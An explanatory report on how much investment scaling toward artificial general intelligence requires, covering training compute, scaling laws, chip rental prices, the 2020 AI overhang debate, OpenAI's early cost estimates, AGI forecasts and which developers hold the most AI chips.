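# How Much Investment Does Scaling Toward Artificial General Intelligence Require?

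## What does scaling toward general intelligence mean, and what does the money buy?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers have pursued it by several routes since the 1950s. Since 2020, most of the money has gone to scaling, in which developers take a neural network, a fairly simple kind of program, make it larger, feed it more data and use more computing power. Computing power (compute) comes from chips, buildings and electricity, so each increase costs money. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI.

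The cost of reaching AGI by scaling depends on how much computation a dollar buys and how much ability that computation produces. Engineers can estimate the first to within a factor of two or three, but estimates of the second rely on extrapolation.

### Training runs and FLOP

A neural network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. A language model starts with random parameters. The computation that produces the finished model is called the training run. During this run, the program works through a huge body of text, predicting each next token (a word or fragment of a word). It measures the error in each prediction and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The average error is called the loss. Developers then usually train the model further, for example by rewarding it for correct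 solutions to math or programming problems.

Engineers count this work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. (FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.) As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which makes roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Five years later xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or some 1,600 times as much. Other runs may have been larger, since leading developers seldom publish the figure.

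### Scaling laws and the scaling hypothesis

Developers were willing to pay for such growth partly because its effect on loss had turned out to be regular. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and plotted their loss against compute, data and number of parameters. On logarithmic axes the points fell close to straight lines, so the loss falls as a power of each quantity. For compute, in the best proportions of data and model size, the relation was roughly:

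loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues refined the picture in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), with a formula that has a floor:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and α and β are each about a third. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The formula implies that model size and data should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. By this rule, a developer with 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters on about 18 trillion tokens.

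A scaling law forecasts loss, which is only a proxy for what a model can do. The scaling hypothesis is the much larger claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent if model, data and compute grow enough. The essayist Gwern Branwen described a strong and a weak form of it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written just after GPT-3 appeared. The strong form holds that researchers with a design that scales well need only train ever larger networks. More sophisticated behaviour then appears because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on everything in its data. The weak form holds that general intelligence needs many components that researchers must invent and tune piece by piece. Compute still matters in the weak form because the components are large and because it speeds up the search for them.

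If the strong form holds, a developer can make progress by buying more compute. If the weak form holds, extra money pays for more experiments, and when general intelligence arrives depends on how quickly those experiments lead to the right ideas.

Branwen's case for the strong form rests on what good prediction requires. A small network can lower its loss by memorising common sums. But a huge body of text contains too many different sums to memorise, and at some point the most compact way to predict the digits after an equals sign is to represent addition itself. GPT-3 seemed to support this argument. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, in much the same design, and it could do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had built into it. Its loss also stayed on the same curve as that of smaller models. But Branwen conceded that the curves did not show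 which abilities each further drop in loss would bring.

The record since then fits neither form fully. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability gained 6 points a year. A change of method therefore more than doubled the pace, which is consistent with the weak form. But reasoning is also a way to use more compute, in training and on each answer, and it builds on the large networks that scaling produced.

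The index has also risen in a straight line while training compute has multiplied each year, so each equal gain has required several times as much compute as the one before. How much this matters depends on what a one-point gain means in practice, and the index has no natural unit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) leaves open whether exponential growth in compute yields linear growth in ability, exponential growth or something in between. It also notes cases in which simple scaling laws broke down.

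### From dollars to effective compute

Two identities connect a budget to a model:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

effective compute = training compute × gain from algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same result with less compute. If a new method halves the FLOP a task requires, adopting it has the same effect as keeping the old method and doubling the number of chips. Effective compute expresses both kinds of gain in one unit.

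| Factor | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a leading training run | 3.5× | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | Epoch AI |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic progress | 3×, with some estimates near 6× | Genewein and colleagues |
| Effective compute | about 10× | Genewein and colleagues |

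The first two rows multiply to 5.2, close to the 5× that Epoch AI measures directly. Most of the growth in training compute has therefore come from larger budgets rather than better chips. Chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier.

The 10× figure for effective compute is deliberately cautious. Genewein and colleagues multiply growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, then round down. Their 2.5 is the growth in spending on computing hardware over a decade, which is slower than the growth in the cost of the largest runs. Replacing the hardware and investment factors with Epoch AI's 5× for training compute gives 15×, and also using the higher estimate of algorithmic progress gives 30×. Forecasters who agree on how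 much compute AGI needs will still disagree about when it will arrive if one assumes 10× and another assumes 30×.

Spending on single training runs may no longer be growing 3.5× a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's own database to track the cost of the most expensive run to date, and finds that this record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. That is only about 2× a year through July 2026. Secrecy could explain part of the gap, since the database can include only runs that outsiders can estimate. Developers may also have shifted money from their largest runs to experiments and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that companywide compute spending is growing faster, at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI.

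The same factors also lower the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the compute cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

### The price of one run

Consider a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022 and still serves as the industry's unit of account. Its rated speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the number precision that developers have commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so suppose that they achieve 40% of the rating:

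- Useful speed per chip: 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s
- Chip-seconds: 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹
- Chip-hours: 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million

A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in about 29 days, and one of 10,000 chips in about nine and a half months. At a round price of $2 per chip-hour, either run would cost about $140 million.

By late 2026, most renters were paying more than $2 an hour. Silicon Data, a firm that tracks chip prices, had its H100 rental index at about $3.11 an hour in November, up nearly 60% in a year, according to the Chinese-language Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). At that rate, the run would cost about $216 million. Other measures differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives one price from actual deals with specialist chip-rental firms and a higher one from advertised rates. SemiAnalysis'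 *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives hourly rates from a model of the cost of owning and operating the chips.

| Price basis | Dollars per chip-hour | Cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled rate, largest cloud companies (SemiAnalysis) | 1.17 | $81 million |
| Modelled rate, retail (SemiAnalysis) | 1.78 | $124 million |
| Transactions, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | $190 million |
| Rental index, November 2026 (星島日報) | 3.11 | $216 million |
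| Advertised median, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | 3.53 | $245 million |

The threefold spread is mostly the difference between owning and renting. A company with its own data centres pays near the top of the table, while a newcomer who needs chips next month pays near the bottom. Large buyers can also negotiate lower prices. China's Tencent reportedly agreed to pay Oracle about $7 billion to use 100,000 chips for five years (Downing, 2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). That comes to about $1.60 per chip-hour, but neither company has named the chips, so outsiders can't work out the price per FLOP.

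The 1.49× in the earlier table tracks what a dollar buys in new chips, so it doesn't reflect rising rents. Someone who rented H100s in November 2026 got over a third fewer FLOP per dollar than a year before. Demand is one likely reason. If it is the main one, then when all developers raise their budgets at once, part of the extra money goes to higher prices instead of more computation. Another possible reason, suggested by the financial site ZeroHedge and also reported by Sing Tao Daily, is that lenders have become less willing to accept chips as collateral, so firms that would have bought chips now rent them. The rise in rents may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply.

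The price customers pay per token, by contrast, plunged. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes this to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Token prices are therefore a poor guide to the cost of compute.

The gain from hardware is clear over a longer period. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million in 2020. The same computation on H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 218,000 chip-hours and cost about $680,000 at the November 2026 index price, without any improvement in methods.

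Each of these sums covers one successful run. A developer's research compute also includes experiments, failed attempts and the generation of training data, and can cost several times as much as the final run.

### What counts as AGI, and when forecasters expect it

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he expects one within two to three years. His co-founder Shane Legg, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, uses a less demanding definition. His "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Digg reported that in November 2026 Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that minimal AGI would arrive before 2028.

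In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) when AI would reach a more demanding milestone, outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. On the assumption that this happens within the century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

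*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, RAND, 2026) defines AGI as systems that match or outperform people at most economically valuable work across many fields. The report also shows how much wording alone can change forecasts. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Different phrasings of the same definition shifted answers by ten to fifteen years.

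Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing. Current systems are consistent with both short and long timelines. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

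## Was progress held back in 2020 because few groups were scaling?

When GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, several technology companies could easily have afforded to build a much larger model, but none had. That July, Jones (2020) argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that the world might be in an overhang, a period in which people could build transformative AI but haven't because nobody has realised it is possible. Once somebody does, the resulting system is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones expected Google, Facebook and similar firms to start projects 100 times larger than GPT-3, with "timelines measured in months".

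### The price of a project 100 times larger

Jones took an existing estimate of $5 million for GPT-3's compute and added a guess of $10 million for labour, based on the length of the paper's author list and the size of OpenAI. He then looked at the largest technology firms. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, for a total of $120 billion, which Jones rounded to $100 billion.

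A hundred times GPT-3's compute would have cost $500 million at the same price per unit. A budget of $1 billion, about 1% of one year's spending by the three firms, would have left room for staff and failed attempts. Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones thought was much further from market. In his view, executives only had to stop treating language models as blue-sky research and start asking when they would turn a profit.

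He also thought the price of compute could fall. The $5 million estimate assumed Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip that cost about $10,000 and ran at 30 trillion operations per second. The usual unit at the time was the petaflop/s-day, which is a day's work at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them. If a buyer spreads the purchase price over one year, the sum for each chip is:

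- V100: 33 chips × $10,000 ÷ 365 days ≈ $900 per petaflop/s-day, which Jones rounded to $1,000
- RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card rated at 125 trillion operations per second: 8 cards × $1,000 ÷ 365 days ≈ $22, which he rounded to $25

At the second price, the hardware for GPT-3 would have cost about $91,000. Jones offered this as a lower bound and doubted that anyone could reach it, because if they could, somebody would have trained GPT-3 much sooner. The estimate leaves out electricity, networking and the time chips spend idle.

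### Limits other than money

Jones considered seven other things that might stop a larger project. The first was that Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Jones suspected that this reflected the short passages of text in their experiments. He was right not to treat it as a hard limit, because GPT-4 was later trained with about 243,000 petaflop/s-days and was a much better model. Short passages were also a limitation in themselves. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and in the standard design the computation needed to handle longer text rises with the square of its length. Jones saw many plausible fixes but thought they might take longer than a few months.

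He was less worried about data. He calculated that a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens, and the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which came two years later, gives a figure closer to 32 trillion. That is harder to reach, but not absurd for a company that can also collect text from the web.

Networking and chip supply were more serious problems. GPT-3 had needed about 500 V100s for a year. A model 1,000 times larger would need 500,000, and Jones did not know whether anyone could make that many chips work together on one computation. He also estimated that GPT-3's chips were about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a single project 100 times larger would have used a whole quarter's sales. Several companies could not have run such projects at once until Nvidia expanded production.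 This was the weakest point in the forecast, since Jones conceded that Nvidia would find it hard to expand production within months.

The last two limits were commercial. The first was competition. No patent or copyright protects a trained model as a patent protects a drug, so if many companies built one, competition could drive profits towards zero and make the first $1 billion hard to justify. Jones replied that replacing human-run systems would earn enough to pay for many companies' research. The second was the cost of running the model. He estimated from GPT-3's electricity use that a dollar bought 500 pages of output. A model 1,000 times larger would cost about $2 a page, which is still cheap compared with a human writer.

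### Branwen's explanation

Readers of Jones's post asked why Google had not already done this, given that its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Gwern Branwen answered there and at greater length in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He wrote that Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the hardware, budgets and people but did not believe that scaling would lead to general intelligence.

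Their past spending supports the first half of that claim. DeepMind's Go-playing programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both published in 2017, were the first models trained on more than 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half of what GPT-3 needed. Google's parent company had therefore paid for computation on nearly the scale of GPT-3 three years earlier.

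Branwen gave a different reason for each laboratory. Google Brain was practical and focused on the short term, building very large models when it expected to use them in a product such as Google Translate. One example was GShard, a 600-billion-parameter model that uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token. DeepMind held the weak form of the scaling hypothesis. Its researchers expected to reproduce the brain one module at a time, which Branwen guessed would take another decade or two. They would use large amounts of compute on a design once it had worked on a hard problem, but because Google funded them, they had no reason to commit everything to one idea.

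OpenAI could not beat DeepMind with DeepMind's own methods because it had neither the staff nor a wealthy parent company. It made what Branwen called a startup's bet that the scaling hypothesis was true and that few others had noticed. If the bet had failed, OpenAI would have lost little, because it had no other way to catch DeepMind.

On 26 October 2020, Branwen noted that no rival had yet announced a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, a tenth as many as GPT-3. Branwen took this as evidence that GPT-3 had not moved rivals. But five months is a short time in which to plan, train and publish a model of that size, so the lack of announcements was weak evidence. Branwen was also inferring what people believed from what they published, and companies don't publish everything they are working on.

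Other commentators replied that a company can scale without a theory of intelligence. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mainly to try out its training software. Google already used the language model BERT in its search engine. They argued that each firm would pay for a bigger model as long as the last one had visibly worked, so OpenAI's conviction had brought the results forward by a few years at most. Branwen did not dispute the figure, but answered that a few years decide who gets there first and are a large share of the time remaining if AGI is only a decade or so away.

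A company can still take longer to reach that point than the evidence seems to warrant. One reader of Jones's post pointed out that carmakers had known for fifteen years that electric cars were coming and had barely changed course. Another doubted that many people at Google could approve spending $15 million, and said that one of them would have to believe GPT-3 had a large market.

### What OpenAI's founders thought AGI would cost

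GPT-3 was much smaller than what its makers thought they would eventually need. OpenAI published some of its founders' early emails while Elon Musk, one of those founders, was suing the company. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, so the selection may favor its side, but the founders wrote them years before the dispute began.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman initially planned to raise only $100 million when they started OpenAI in late 2015, and Musk urged them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding hopeless, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

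OpenAI's founders also began without much faith in scale. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, told Elon Musk that nobody could yet build AI because the key ideas were missing. He thought large clusters of chips were worth having but mattered less than top people. Sixteen months later his view had changed, according to his emails, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. OpenAI was then training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and it kept improving as it got more computation. Engineers had also learned to make hundreds of chips work on one experiment. Sutskever now attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly, and he thought the smallest cluster that could compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

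In July 2017 he said AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". His immediate request was only to go from 600 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks) to 5,000, for at most $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He listed several ideas that were still missing, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to test candidates in a week or so.

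The $10 billion figure depended on a very optimistic forecast for chips. Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times. At that rate, an overnight experiment might produce AGI in as little as four years if researchers had the right algorithm, which would take them another two to four years to find. That implied AGI sometime between 2023 and 2025. Hardware improved much more slowly, and Anthropic spent nearly as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone as Sutskever had estimated for the whole project.

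The founders were soon talking about annual budgets. In January 2018 Brockman proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. Musk wanted to fold OpenAI into Tesla, which by OpenAI's account would have brought a budget of $1 billion at once and much more later. He left instead, and in December 2018 wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI later wrote that all the founders had understood in 2017 that they would need billions a year. In his July 2017 email, Sutskever also put the need in the billions, but as a total rather than a yearly figure.

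The people who believed in scaling therefore could not pay for much of it. They set up a for-profit company in March 2019 to attract investors, and Microsoft put in $1 billion that year. Even then, a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 would have cost at least half of that $1 billion at 2020 prices.

### How the predictions turned out

Epoch AI lists the compute and number of chips used in many of the largest training runs, mostly from its own estimates. The multiples below use 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP as GPT-3's training compute.

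| Model | Developer | Published | Training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 | 4,480 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 | 6,144 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 | 25,000 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 160 | 57,000 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1,100 | 80,000 |

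Jones was right that companies could afford such projects, but they took longer to run them than he predicted. GPT-4 came out 32 months after his post and fell short of 100 times GPT-3's scale. The first model in the list to pass that mark, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, came out more than three years after the post. Models are released some time after companies decide to fund them, but that delay is too short to make his forecast of months correct.

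The sudden jump that Jones feared did not happen either. Compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, slightly below the 5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds for leading language models since 2020. If a large overhang had collapsed all at once, growth in this period would have been well above the trend.

Nine months after his post, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'" and wrote that events had fallen well short of his fears. He had assumed his reaction to GPT-3 was typical, but almost nobody else had responded so strongly. He still believed that AI projects could run on vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who controlled those budgets had proved much harder than he had expected, and he was not unhappy about that. He now saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months. PaLM came close at eight times, and GPT-4 far exceeded ten times about five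 months after his deadline.

Branwen made the opposite mistake. He had thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, much less start an arms race, but by May 2022 several had built their own equivalents. In the discussion under Jones's post, he wrote that DeepMind had moved to scaling fairly quickly and Google Brain somewhat later, while Facebook's laboratory was doing so reluctantly. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he then predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity panicked rivals into releasing their own. Google merged its two laboratories and told the combined group to build a competitor, which became Gemini.

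### Belief, engineering, chips and revenue

In 2020, OpenAI wanted a model 100 times larger but could not easily pay for it, while Google could have paid but did not want one. Having few groups working on scaling delayed progress, but more believers in scaling would not have removed the other obstacles.

A lack of belief in scaling best explains why Google and DeepMind did not build something like GPT-3 first. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* traced which groups reproduced GPT-3 and what slowed them down. It concluded that DeepMind and Google seemed to lack only the insight into how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale. This probably delayed progress by less than three years, the gap between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. The transformer dates from 2017, and the scaling laws from January 2020. After GPT-3, belief in scaling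 spread quickly among the leading laboratories, so a lack of it explains little of the wait that followed. OpenAI was already convinced and still took almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Most other organisations faced more ordinary obstacles. Across all its cases, Rethink Priorities ranked access to compute as the biggest and engineering skill as the second. Skill and money could partly replace each other. By May 2022, only the top laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3 with about $2 million for compute, but a team of about four people with some experience of large models could have done it with $10 million. That month Meta released OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* notes that outsiders could then get such a model much more easily.

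Engineering could hold back even a very rich company like Microsoft. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent chief executive Satya Nadella an email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI*, which later became a court exhibit. Scott (2019) wrote that Microsoft had needed about six months to copy BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, even though it had the design, because its infrastructure was not up to the task. He thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. He added that its deep learning teams were small and would still have to learn how to scale after they got more resources. Confino (2024), in Fortune, credits the exchange with starting Microsoft's investment in AI.

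Yet less than a year after Scott's email, and before GPT-3 appeared, Microsoft had trained the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. By October 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia had trained a model with more parameters and compute than GPT-3. Poor engineering seems to have delayed a determined company by a year or two. The same problem returned at each new size, however, because a cluster of 25,000 chips fails in ways that one of 5,000 does not.

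Chip supply did not stop Google from building a model like GPT-3. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs. By Jones's figures, a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 needed 50,000 V100s for a year, so 100,000 V100s could have trained it in six months. Google's chips in 2017 were slower than V100s, scattered, and busy with other work, but they could easily have trained a model the size of GPT-3. For everyone who bought from Nvidia, supply mattered more as they sought to train larger models. Branwen described a continuing shortage in 2022, when many researchers had never had access to an A100, the chip that followed the V100. Scarcity therefore partly explains why several firms did not train a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 in 2021, but it explains little of why they had not matched GPT-3 in 2019.

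The remaining obstacle was the lack of proof that anyone would pay. Intel turned down 15% of OpenAI for $1 billion in 2017 because it did not expect AI to bring a return, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*. Microsoft's executives also had doubts. When Nadella emailed them in January 2018 about OpenAI's discount on Microsoft's cloud service, one person in the exchange complained of not being able to tell what research OpenAI was doing, according to Channels TV's *Microsoft Boss To Testify On His Role In OpenAI's Founding* (2026). Scott was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", and Microsoft was motivated partly by fear of losing OpenAI to Amazon's cloud business, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* (2026). At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Nadella testified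 that the return on the investment could just as easily have been zero, GeekWire reported.

Microsoft thus paid for scaling without sharing OpenAI's view of AGI. This supports the claim that firms will scale for ordinary commercial reasons, although in this case a group that believed in AGI first had to show Microsoft something worth buying. Revenue from ChatGPT cannot explain the timing of GPT-4, which came out less than four months after ChatGPT's launch and must have been well under way before it. But that revenue helps explain why Google then reorganised its research around one model and why the next investments were so much larger.

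## How many groups are scaling now, and would more of them speed progress?

In 2020 OpenAI was almost alone in betting everything on scaling. By mid-2025 at least a dozen developers had trained models with more than 30 times the compute of GPT-3. Only about five of them had chip supplies comparable to the leaders', and the number of developers with that many chips matters more for the pace of progress than the total number of AGI projects.

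### Organisations that say they pursue AGI

Baum (2017) tried to find every active project and counted 45 in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) searched more widely and found 72 in 37 countries in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. The wider search also found projects that the first had missed, which raised the 2017 count to 70, so the field had barely grown. Of those 70 projects, 57 were still running in 2020. Both totals are lower bounds because the searches relied on public information, mostly in English.

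The survey covered any project working on AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, whatever its method or size. The largest had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were academic efforts in Lausanne to simulate brains, unrelated to scaling language models. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project, and they excluded many organisations that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it. Anthropic and xAI, two of today's best-resourced developers, did not exist when the survey was done.

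### Developers of very large models

A count of finished models comes closer to the question. As of June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the compute of GPT-4. They came from twelve developers:

- United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection
- China: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai)
- Elsewhere: Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia

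Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Developers often disclose too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI inferred many of the figures from test scores. When it tried this method on models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might have passed the threshold. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not among the twelve.

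The list has grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within months. But a fixed threshold costs less to reach every year, so a rising count mostly shows followers reaching the scale that the leaders reached earlier. Epoch AI also counted the notable models each year that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, a threshold that rises with the leaders. The median since 2010 has been three models a year. The count has grown by roughly 11% a year, but the trend is weak.

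Training compute has also become a poorer guide to who is ahead. GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A ranking based on pretraining runs would have made OpenAI appear to shrink in 2025, even though it quadrupled its computing power that year.

### Who has the chips

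About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An H100-equivalent is hardware with the same rated speed as one Nvidia H100, here at 8-bit precision, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* derives the totals from chipmakers' revenue, company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its uncertainty intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central figure.

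Chips take time to install after they are sold. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and if it takes six, about 12 million. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, which is 11% of the larger figure and 14% of the smaller, so Epoch AI gives OpenAI's share as 10% to 15%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains where the 1.7 million figure comes from. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that each year's addition contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time, and converted the capacity into a number of chips. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025, $16.3 billion, by market rents for chips, which gave 1.64 million.

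The other estimates are weaker. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have been biased. Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a smaller fleet, although Anthropic also uses cheaper chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than any other company, and perhaps 69% of them were running. Its finance chief said that about half of its machine learning compute served cloud customers. Epoch AI then guessed that Google DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of that half and 57% of the rest. Meta splits its chips between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimated that the laboratory gets about half, but calls this figure rough. It based its estimate for xAI mainly on the company's two large data centres in Memphis. SpaceX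 has since bought xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI.

The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026). The last column shows each median divided by 16 million.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
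| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they had about 6.1 million chips, or 38%. If only 12 million chips were running, 6.1 million would be just over half, but slower installation would also lower the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta, so the combined share was probably still under half. The rest went to smaller developers, other companies' use of open models, advertising systems, biology, robotics and much else.

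Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies are often called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, mostly from these five companies.

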